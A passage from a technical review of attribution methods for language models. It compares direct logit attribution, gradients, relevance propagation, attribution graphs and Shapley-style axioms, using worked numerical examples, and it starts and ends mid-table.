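| Log-odds against the third token | +1 | +0.2 |
| Log-probability, first-order | +0.34 | −0.03 |
| Log-probability, removal effect | +0.56 | 0.00 |

The component favours the rival over the target at every temperature. At temperature 1 this hardly matters, because the rival has only 6% of the probability and most of what the target gains comes from the third token. At temperature 5 the rival has 25%, so its gain takes more probability from the target.

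The first-order effect changes sign at a temperature of about 2.9. The removal effect changes sign just above 5, because removing the component also removes most of the rival's probability. People normally generate text at lower temperatures than these, but the temperature at which the sign changes depends on how far apart the logits are. If the logits were 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the first-order effect of the same component would change sign at about 0.7, which is an ordinary setting.

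The log-odds and every component's contribution to them shrink by the same factor of 5, so the contributions keep their ranking and signs. An analyst who explains log-odds can therefore ignore the temperature, apart from the overall scale, but one who explains a log-probability has to use the temperature at which the model produced the text.

The two scores are closely related, because the formula for the log-probability is equivalent to

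Δ ln p_y ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ · (Δz_y − Δzᵢ) / T

Each term is the component's effect on the log-odds between the target and one other token, weighted by the other token's probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves a matching result for class activation maps, a family of image heatmaps. The heatmap for a probability is a probability-weighted sum of differences between heatmaps for logits.

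At a very high temperature, all tokens become equally likely, and the weighted average becomes the plain average that Chen and colleagues subtract. In that limit, centring therefore gives the direction of a component's effect on the log-probability. In the example, the component's centred contribution is 1 − 4/3 = −0.33, but its first-order effect at temperature 1 is +0.34. At a very low temperature, one token usually has nearly all the probability. If that token is not the target, a component's effect on the target's log-probability approaches its effect on the target's log-odds against that token.

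To attribute the log-probability at the model's actual temperature, we can subtract the probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors instead of the plain average. With the final norm frozen, this gives each component a fixed first-order share. The shares sum to (z_y − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ) / T, which exceeds the log-probability ln p_y by the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. In the example at temperature 1, the log-probability is −0.76 and the entropy is 0.89, so the shares sum to 0.13. The readout vector also changes from prompt to prompt, because it depends on the probabilities.

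### Confident predictions have small gradients

A probability cannot exceed 1, so its gradient shrinks toward zero as it approaches 1. The derivative of a token's probability p_y with respect to its own logit is p_y(1 − p_y) / T. At temperature 1, this is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.001 when it is 0.999. The attention softmax saturates in the same way, which hides important positions from gradient-based attribution.

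Suppose there are only two tokens, the target's logit is 10 higher than the other token's, and one component contributes 12 to the target's logit. Without that component, the target's logit would be 2 lower than the other token's, and its probability would fall from 0.99995 to 0.12.

| Score at temperature 1 | First-order attribution | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 12 | 12 |
| Log-probability | 0.0005 | 2.13 |
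| Probability | 0.0005 | 0.88 |

The component determines the prediction but receives almost no attribution from the gradient of the probability. Taking the logarithm does not fix this, because the derivative of ln p_y is (1 − p_y) / T, which also approaches zero when the token is nearly certain. The logarithm does help with unlikely tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.001, adding 1 to its logit raises the probability by only about 0.002 but raises the log-probability by almost 1.

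Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities in a few image heatmaps and mostly saw no visible difference from probabilities. At a given input, the gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so using log-probabilities scales the whole heatmap by one factor, which normalization removes. They did find a difference with a method that collects gradients along a path of intermediate images, because p varies along the path and so the gradients get different weights.

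Adding up gradients along a path also solves the saturation problem. If we increase the component in the example gradually from zero to its full size and add up the gradients, we recover the full 0.88. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities for path methods and suggest that methods that use a single gradient, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits.

The experimental evidence does not clearly support this division. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the opposite pattern on images. Grad-CAM-type methods tended to do better when explaining probabilities, path methods did better with logits, and results for plain gradients fluctuated. The paper also notes that attribution methods often do not distinguish clearly between logits and probabilities. For example, Grad-CAM's original description uses logits, but Lerma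 and Lucas found an implementation that uses probabilities. Two studies may therefore apply a method with the same name to different outputs.

### Dividing a probability step by step

An analyst can also divide the probability itself without any gradient. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that contradict the documents a model has received. It applies the logit lens after every attention layer and MLP and records how much the answer token's probability changed. The changes add up exactly to the final probability, because each step starts where the previous one ended.

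Although this sum is exact, a layer's share depends on what came before it. Suppose two layers each add 3 to a token's log-odds, which start at zero. The earlier layer raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, and the later one raises it from 0.95 to 0.998. The earlier layer's share is therefore 0.45 and the later one's is 0.045, even though both add the same amount to the log-odds.

The softmax also prevents a simple split of an attention layer's share among its heads. Lu and colleagues divide that share in proportion to the exponential of each head's contribution to the token's logit. Exponentials are always positive, so all heads in a layer get shares with the same sign, even if some raise the logit and others lower it. For example, if a layer raises the probability by 0.20 and its two heads contribute +3 and −1 to the logit, their shares are 0.196 and 0.004.

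Lu and colleagues read the intermediate probabilities without applying the final norm, so the norm gets its own share. If the unnormalized logits of two tokens are 20 and 10, the leading token appears almost certain. If the norm then divides both by 10, its probability is 0.73, and the norm gets a share of −0.27. In Llama2-7B, one of their models, a large share for the norm on numerals was a sign of a hallucinated answer. They report that the method works as a detector on five models, but this only requires the shares to differ between good and bad answers, not to match removal effects.

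### What an attribution of one logit misses

Explaining the target token's logit avoids saturation but misses a component's effect on other tokens. Suppose a head lowers the logit of every competing token by 3 and leaves the target's logit unchanged. The head's attribution is zero for the target's logit and +3 for the log-odds of the target against any competing token. Its effect on the target's log-probability depends on how much probability the competing tokens have.

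*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) discusses this trade-off. Its method passes the target's unembedding vector backward through a frozen model and scores each component by how well its output matches the resulting vector. It starts from the logit because the signal passed backward through the final softmax would almost vanish on confident predictions. Any error made at the softmax would also spread through the entire network, because no linear path leads around it.

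The method was tested by removing every attention head and MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then restoring them in order of their scores. On name-completion prompts like the one about Alice and Bob, restoring only the highest-ranked components raised the correct name's probability to more than 140% of its normal value. The probability then fell as components that lower it were restored. Across all numbers of restored components, the method scored 86.9 on this task, compared with 92.9 for ranking attention heads by how active they were. On a set of factual prompts, the method did better, scoring 123.5 against 92.8.

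Jantsch and colleagues attribute the lower score on names partly to approximation errors and partly to explaining logits, which misses gains from lowering the logits of competing tokens. They also say that the method misses the task's "negative name mover" heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. Explaining only the target's logit necessarily leaves out a head's effects on competing tokens, but it does not by itself explain why the method misses these heads, since any ordinary logit attribution gives a negative score to a head that lowers the target's own logit.

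They mention two possible remedies but test neither. One is to raise the temperature of the final softmax, which they credit to earlier work on relevance propagation. In the two-token example, a temperature of 5 lowers the target's probability to 0.88 and raises the component's first-order attribution from 0.0005 to 0.25. But the attribution then explains a flatter distribution than the one the model used, and with three or more tokens, raising the temperature can reverse the sign of an effect. Edin and colleagues accept a similar distortion when they recompute attention weights at a temperature of 2. The other remedy is to run a separate attribution for the suppression, starting from a target based on the remaining logits.

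### Neurons that act like a temperature

Models can also adjust their own confidence, with the same effect as changing the temperature. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how certain neurons in the last MLP, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons, do this. Earlier researchers had noticed these neurons because their output vectors were unusually long but had almost no direct effect on the logits. Training normally penalizes large weights, so the neurons had to be useful in some other way.

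GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding maps about a dozen directions in it to almost nothing, so they have almost no direct influence on any logit. Confidence neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. Their output makes the residual vector longer, so the final normalization shrinks all the logits together.

Suppose the stream has length 10 and a confidence neuron adds a vector of length 6.6 at right angles to it. The new length is 12, so every logit is multiplied by 10 / 12, as if the temperature had risen from 1 to 1.2. Log-odds of 6 become 5, and odds of about 400 to 1 become about 150 to 1. DLA gives the neuron 0, although its removal effect on the log-odds is 5 − 6 = −1.

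Stolfo and colleagues measured this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and recording how much the loss changed, with the norm recomputed and then with it frozen. Freezing the norm made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six confidence neurons, the difference was large, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect on the loss remained. They also found confidence neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, and warn that standard methods such as DLA would miss them.

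The neurons seem to limit the loss from confident mistakes. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very high losses when it confidently predicts a wrong token. It is especially active on repeated text, where the model can predict the next token by copying. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the repetition, fixed the neuron's activation at its average from the first reading. This reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

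This neuron gets much of its input from induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and promote whatever followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of them, the neuron's activation fell nearly to its level on the first reading. An induction head therefore raises the copied token's logit directly and limits the model's confidence through this neuron, but DLA includes only the direct contribution.

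The same paper identifies token frequency neurons, which adjust confidence in another way. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. DLA can detect this direct effect on the logits, but not if the score is the log-odds between two equally common tokens, where the contribution cancels. The neurons can still change those two tokens' probabilities by moving probability between common and rare tokens elsewhere in the vocabulary.

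### Is it only a temperature?

Changing the temperature never changes which token has the highest logit. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports changes in the top token after disabling confidence neurons. The researchers gave models a false statement followed by the same sentence without its ending, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and always took the most probable token as the answer. The model can copy the false ending, use what it learned in training, or give some other answer.

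In Phi-1.5, replacing the activations of 12 confidence neurons with their averages changed some answers to copies of the statement. This happened to 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the statement nor the model's own knowledge, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. It happened to 0.4% of the answers that had come from the model's own knowledge, compared with 0.2% for random sets. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of answers in the most affected group changed to copies.

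These neurons must therefore affect the order of the tokens as well as scale the logits. The effect on order is small, and clearer in some models than in others. The total number of changed answers was around the 99th percentile of random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only around the 91st or 92nd in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons also had shorter output vectors than other neurons, so length is not a reliable way to find them. The account by Stolfo and colleagues is still in use, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the neurons as a hedging mechanism that works through the norm.

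### Confidence neurons without LayerNorm

If confidence neurons work through the norm, they should stop working in a model that divides by a constant. Baroni and colleagues could test this on GPT-2 models from which they had removed LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons stood out both before and after the removal for their long output vectors and almost no direct effect on the logits.

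Replacing the activations of all three neurons with their averages lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3%, but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither measure changed. This result did not follow from the arithmetic alone, as the disappearance of the DLA error did, because the neurons could also have been writing to directions that the unembedding reads. It shows that practically all of their average effect in GPT-2 Medium went through the norm. It does not rule out the occasional changes of answer that Tighidet and colleagues counted, which would hardly affect an average.

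The model without LayerNorm was also less well calibrated, with the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rising to 0.034. For the original model, Baroni and colleagues report a gap of 0.0019 but a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct number is probably 0.019.

Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of this overconfidence. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three of these neurons in the control model that kept LayerNorm. Its entropy fell to the level of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. They suggest that attention layers and MLPs may also become worse at representing uncertainty when the size of their inputs varies more.

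In the largest model, GPT-2 XL, removing LayerNorm hardly affected confidence. The calibration gap rose from 0.022 to 0.025, and the entropy fell from 2.40 to 2.38, which was still above the control model's 2.36.

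## How do researchers make the model linear again, and how well does it work?

Many attribution methods freeze all the norms, gates and attention weights at the values the model computed on one prompt. This leaves a linear map that gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. But its derivative differs from the model's, so it may respond differently when something changes.

### Freezing a single operation

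The Swish function, a · σ(a), is a simple case. At a = 2, σ(a) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If we freeze σ(a) at 0.88, the function becomes the straight line 0.88a, which passes through the same point. Swish's true slope at a = 2 is 1.09, because raising a also raises σ(a).

| Change in a | True change in output | Frozen estimate | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1.9 | −0.109 | −0.088 | −0.109 |
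| From 2 to 0 | −1.76 | −1.76 | −2.18 |
| From 2 to −2 | −2.00 | −3.52 | −4.36 |

The gradient is accurate for small changes to *a*, and the frozen line is accurate when *a* is removed completely. Neither is accurate when *a* changes to a very different value.

The same holds for a whole network. Leaving out constant terms, we can write its output as y = A(x) · x, where the matrix A(x) contains all the recorded norms, gates and attention weights. The derivative of y is A(x) plus a term for how A(x) changes with x, and freezing drops that term. On a new input x, the map frozen at the old input x₀ has an error of (A(x₀) − A(x)) · x, which depends on how much the norms, gates and attention weights change between the two inputs.

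### One matrix for one prompt

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) applies this idea most literally, by computing the matrix itself as a "detached" Jacobian. A Jacobian is the matrix of all partial derivatives of an output vector with respect to an input vector, and "detached" means that the software treats the frozen quantities as constants when it takes derivatives. Each input token has its own matrix. Multiplying every token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector with an error of about 10⁻⁶ in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output.

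This exactness does not establish that the matrix attributes the output correctly, because many different matrices give the same output on a single input. If inputs x and y are both 1 and the output is 3, the rules 3x + 0y and x + 2y fit equally well but divide the credit differently. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stream has 3,072 dimensions, so each token's matrix has over nine million entries, but matching the output imposes only 3,072 conditions on them. A match confirms that the code has frozen every nonlinear operation, but only an intervention can test whether the matrix predicts what happens when an embedding changes.

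### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), first developed for image classifiers, uses the frozen model without constructing its matrix. It passes the output score backward through the layers, and each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

Proportional shares become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute +10 and −9.9 to a unit with a relevance of 1, their shares are 100 and −99. One common variant therefore adds a small number to the denominator, and another favours positive contributions. Chen and colleagues, whose method also passes credit backward through a frozen model, set a minimum for the denominator for the same reason.

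In transformers, the norms also break conservation, because they make first-order attributions cancel. In 2022, Ali and colleagues restored conservation by freezing the norms' divisors and the attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP (2024) instead passes relevance through the attention softmax using a first-order expansion. These are the frozen and unfrozen versions that Chen and colleagues compared on the prompt about Alice and Bob.

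Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, bring such rules into attribution patching. They replace the gradient with the coefficient that LRP computes, which takes no additional passes through the model. RelP treats the nonlinear operations as follows:

| Operation | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | The divisor |
| GELU or Swish activation | The factor that multiplies the input |
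| Attention | The attention weights |
| Gate times value | Half of the product (the half rule) |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on name completion, using 100 pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was the right answer. They measured effects on the difference between the two names' logits, and correlated each method's estimates with the exact effects from activation patching. RelP's correlations were higher across eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, with the largest gains for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP.

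The improvement is large, but it comes from a single task with three sentence templates. The correlation also does not measure whether the estimates have the right overall scale, and a few components with large effects can dominate it. It is unclear which rule helps most, but the rules for activations and attention may matter more than the one for norms, because Baroni and colleagues found on a similar task that removing the norms from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate.

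In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the features that make Pythia-70M match verbs to their subjects. RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which averages gradients over many intermediate states and so takes more computation.

### How much credit disappears along the way

Layer-wise Target Propagation, the method of Jantsch and colleagues, also passes a signal backward through a frozen model, but it does not freeze the gates and attention weights completely. It sends half of the signal along the linear path through the values, and the other half through the gates in an MLP or through the queries and keys in an attention head. For the attention softmax, it uses AttnLRP's expansion, which includes a constant term that belongs to no input, so the credit assigned to that term is lost.

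They measured the loss on 200 factual prompts. About 2.3% of the credit disappeared per layer, with more lost in late layers than in early ones. At the input, the average residual was 0.73, where 0 means the attributions account for the whole logit. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers, so losing 2.3% of the original logit in each layer would remove 74% of it in total.

Gradient times input had a residual of 1.01, close to the 1 we would get if the norms made the attributions cancel completely. The plain gradient had a residual of 6.59, but it isn't expected to add up to the logit because it isn't multiplied by the input.

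Despite its large residual, Layer-wise Target Propagation is good at finding important heads. Jantsch and colleagues compared it with exact patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 name-completion prompts. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of their top 20 heads were the same. Among the heads with a real effect, the signs always agreed and the rank correlation was 0.905. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them have almost no effect, and their order is mostly noise.

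The method is also fast. On a set of long question-answering prompts it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

### Attribution graphs

LRP can freeze an MLP, but it then assigns credit to neurons, which often respond to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to compute an MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for a small 18-layer research model.

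Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder changes the model too much. In the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. They freeze the attention weights and the norms' divisors, and at every layer and position they add a fixed vector equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's output. With these corrections, all activations and logits match the original model's exactly.

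An attribution graph shows how the parts of this replacement model contribute to its output. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features, output logits and corrections (called error nodes). Each edge's weight is the source's activation times a fixed number, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to that feature's input. Hanna and colleagues point out that one backward pass from a feature gives all of its incoming edge weights exactly, whereas measuring effects by removing features takes a forward pass for each feature removed. Their library, *circuit-tracer*, makes these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

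The graph is linear only from one feature to the next, because each feature still switches off below a threshold. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 3 receives +4, +2 and −1 from other features and +1 from an error node, for a total of 6. If we remove the +4, the input falls to 2 and the feature switches off, whereas a purely linear prediction would leave it at a third of its original strength.

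In one example, Haiku answers "36+59=". The graph has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But when they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, where the same reasoning would have predicted 92.

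Some graphs explain little because attention is frozen. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". But it doesn't show that the model attends to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph leads from the correct option to the answer "B" without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "essentially useless" and say that they chose case studies where attention was not central.

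They have since become easier to make for public models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest. Some of these have an extra linear path from the MLP's input to its output, which handles the part of the MLP's behaviour that is already linear and needs no freezing.

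### Do the graphs predict interventions?

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs of the 18-layer model in three ways. They first removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the output distribution changed. A feature's total influence in the graph, summed over all paths to the output, predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation alone.

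They then measured how removing one feature changed the activity of later ones. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features are connected, but the comparison used absolute values, so it did not test whether the graphs had the signs right.

In the hardest test, researchers applied the same perturbation to the replacement model and the real one and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. The agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen norms are responsible. In the real model, a perturbation that lengthens the stream makes every later norm divide by a larger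 number, which limits the perturbation's growth in a way that frozen norms cannot.

All of these experiments also froze attention in the real model, so they can't detect errors caused by freezing it, and agreement with an ordinary run of the model could be lower. The researchers also note that their interventions confirm direct connections almost automatically, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. The interventions are more informative about whether effects continue along the later steps of a path. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed several features together and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values to change the output. These results support the general outline of a mechanism better than they support individual edge weights.

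Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. To complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" correctly, GPT-2 Small must output a number greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that together raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders with about 590,000 features, built a graph for this one prompt, and then varied the first year to see what the most influential features did.

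Several features promoted larger numbers, and one responded only when the first year was between 6 and 14. But the feature with the strongest edge to the answer 18 promoted numbers above 60 regardless of the first year. It promoted 62 even when the first year was 90. Goodfire calls this lack of dependence on the input puzzling.

Goodfire measured each feature's direct contribution to the logits, which is its activation times a fixed vector. Changing the first year can make this contribution stronger or weaker, but can't move the point where it switches from lowering logits to raising them. Comparing two years therefore takes several features that are active for different inputs. A graph built from one prompt shows only the features active on that prompt, so it may omit most of the others that the mechanism needs.

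### One matrix for many prompts

Averaging over many prompts gives a linear map that isn't tied to any one of them. In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they compute how a small change in the residual stream at one position would change the final residual stream at that position and every later one. They average these Jacobians over positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer. To read a state, they multiply it by its layer's matrix, apply the final norm and the unembedding, and list the highest-scoring tokens. The logit lens uses the same steps but skips the matrix multiplication.

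The Jacobian lens uses the model's ordinary derivatives, although a variant with frozen attention gave qualitatively similar results. It averages these derivatives across contexts, so it may not reproduce the model's output on any given prompt. If a direction raises a word's logit by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is 0 and the lens misses the effect. The lens is meant to find the words that a state would make more likely in general, not how the model uses that state in one context.

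In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. The lens gave words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they suppressed the part of the stream that the lens describes, the model still wrote fluently but did worse on complex reasoning. This shows that these directions matter, but it is a weaker result than predicting the size of an effect on a particular prompt would be. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, perhaps because the derivatives vary more between prompts when more nonlinear layers follow.

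An independent replication posted online in 2026 found that the Jacobian lens had no advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2. On 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. It was also worse at predicting the following five tokens, a task that should have suited it better. The replication computed the lens's matrices from at most 150 texts instead of a thousand, but going from 30 texts to 150 made almost no difference.

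Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far worse than the logit lens's rank. The first token of a text has an unusually long vector in GPT-2, and such outliers may distort the average. The logit lens is also hard to improve on in GPT-2 because it works unusually well there. The replication suggests that an averaged Jacobian may not be better in every model, but it provides little evidence about much larger models such as Sonnet 4.5.

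### What happens when later paths are cut

Because of a programming error, Saha Roy (2026) accidentally measured how much accuracy an attribution loses when it ignores later attention layers. *Characterize Then Distill* studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. The model writes each code one character at a time, and the score was the log-odds of the chosen character against the alternatives. For ten character choices on one record, Saha Roy replaced the output of each of the model's 1,600 attention heads with its average over the record, measured the exact effect, and compared it with several estimates.

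| Estimate | Correlation with exact effect | Share of the top 20 heads' effect recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, all paths intact | 0.84 | 92% |
| First-order, later attention cut | 0.36 | 48% |
| Direct logit attribution | −0.11 to 0.07 | – |

The code had detached the output of every attention layer, so the gradient from an early head could not pass through any later one. Integrated gradients reached only 0.22 with the outputs detached and 0.63 without detaching them, presumably because the method interpolates all layers at once and puts the model in unusual states.

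The experiment behind the 0.36 figure did not separately measure the effect of freezing attention weights. Freezing them blocks only the paths through later queries and keys and leaves the path through the values open, so it may do less harm.

Direct logit attribution (DLA) did even worse. It omits all later layers, and it counts a head's whole output, whereas the experiment replaced that output with its average. A head that writes the same vector at every position can therefore have a large DLA but no effect in this test.

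DLA did better when the model was choosing between two similar codes. Over 1,959 such choices, its typical rank correlation with the exact effects was 0.40, compared with 0.69 for first-order attribution. Both correlations cover only heads that first-order attribution had already selected for exact testing. DLA identified the important heads in the last layer, but it gave one head in layer 30 of 40 a share of 0.05, although removing that head eliminated 0.27 of the score.

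### Why freezing helps in some tests and hurts in others

In the earlier example of a stream (6, 8) followed by a norm, the same approximation can both succeed and fail. The logit is 10 times the first coordinate divided by the stream's length, so it starts at 6.

| New stream | Exact change in the logit | With frozen divisor | With ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), same length | +4 | +4 | +6.4 |
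| (3, 4), same direction | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| (6, 0), one component removed | +4 | 0 | +3.84 |

A frozen divisor is exact when the length of the stream stays the same. This is probably nearly true in the RelP experiment, where the two prompts differ only in their names. The ordinary gradient does badly there because it extrapolates from a tiny change to a large one. When an intervention mainly changes the length, the frozen estimate fails. This is why freezing the norm hid most of the effect of the confidence neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied, even though it improved token attribution in the GIM experiments.

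The best setting also depends on which part of the model is under study. Jantsch and colleagues varied how much of their signal goes through the gates, queries and keys, which other methods freeze, with the rest going through the values. Sending 50–70% through the values worked best for ranking input tokens, but only about 20% worked best for ranking heads and neurons. Many components may work mainly by changing what later layers select, and freezing removes their credit for this.

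A test can also favour methods that freeze attention if the experimenter holds attention fixed during the intervention. It then measures just how information flows for a given attention pattern. Only an intervention that lets everything change is a fair test of how well a method predicts what the released model would do.

### What an error term can tell us

An error node in an attribution graph measures the part of an MLP's output that the features do not reproduce. Its edges measure how strongly that part affects each later feature or logit, so an analyst can see where the explanation is incomplete. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance. But only 61% of the total influence on the output could be traced back to input tokens, because tracing along a path stops at any error node.

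The error node doesn't show what caused the missing part, because it has no incoming edges. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed that features related to refusal were active, but not what in the request had activated them.

The error is also fixed at its value from the original run. In the real model it would change, so an intervention may have effects through the error that the graph does not predict. The local replacement model would match the output exactly even with a useless transcoder, because the error nodes would supply everything the features did not. A small error does not prove that the mechanism is correct either. According to Ameisen and colleagues, even a transcoder with no error on its training data could compute the outputs differently from the model.

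Frozen attention weights and norms produce no error node, because the frozen values are correct on the original run. The graph for "Aunt Sally" can therefore account for the whole prediction and still omit the reason for it. An exact sum doesn't guarantee a good explanation in other methods either. DLA leaves no residual but did badly in Saha Roy's first test, whereas Layer-wise Target Propagation found the important heads on another task despite failing to account for most of the logit.

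## Which guarantees does each attribution method keep?

In the example with the stream (6, 8), component B contributes 0 by direct logit attribution (DLA), −4 by removal and −3.84 by its gradient. These numbers measure different things, so no experiment can show that one of them is the true contribution. We can still compare the methods by listing the properties, called axioms, that a reasonable division of the score should have, and checking which methods have them. Researchers borrowed most of these axioms from economics, where they are used to divide the cost of a project among the people who share it.

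Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) took an axiomatic approach in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because they could not think of a test that would show whether a strange-looking attribution was caused by the altered inputs, the model or the attribution method.

### Six axioms

Suppose a score F depends on components x₁, …, xₙ, and x′ is the baseline. A method gives each component a contribution aᵢ. The axioms are:

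- Completeness: the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single component and their scores differ, that component's contribution is not zero.
- Null player: if F never changes with xᵢ, whatever the other components are, then aᵢ = 0.
- Symmetry: if swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes F, and the two are equal in the input and equal in the baseline, then aᵢ = aⱼ.
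- Linearity: the contributions to a combined score pF + qG are p times the contributions to F plus q times the contributions to G.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that produce the same output on every input get the same contributions.

Completeness implies sensitivity, as long as unchanged components receive zero attribution. If F is linear and the baseline is zero, all the methods compared here agree and satisfy all six axioms.

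### Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The contributions add up to the integral of the rate at which F changes along the line, which is F(x) − F(x′), and this proves completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that using 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral.

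Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, present DeepLIFT, which compares every neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. If a function g takes a single input z = z₁ + z₂ + …, DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives each part

aᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) · (g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′)

The fraction is the average slope of g between the reference and the input. DeepLIFT multiplies these slopes across layers, as backpropagation multiplies derivatives, so it needs only one backward pass. For a softcap with a reference of zero, the rule is the same as proportional rescaling.

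The rescale rule covers functions of one input, such as tanh, but not norms or gates. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of the method that also has a rule for products. This rule multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor's old and new values. With a reference of zero, it becomes the half rule.

For Shapley values, we switch the components from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, record how much each one changes the score, and average over all possible orders:

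aᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here S runs over all sets of components that exclude i, and v(S) is the score when the components in S have their actual values and the rest are at the baseline. The removal effect is the term of this sum in which all other components are present. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ scores, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider it generally infeasible for more than 20 features.

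These methods can disagree even on a simple function. In the softcap example, three components contribute 40, 20 and −30 to a raw logit of 30, and a cap of 30 reduces it to 22.85.

| Method, with a baseline of zero | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
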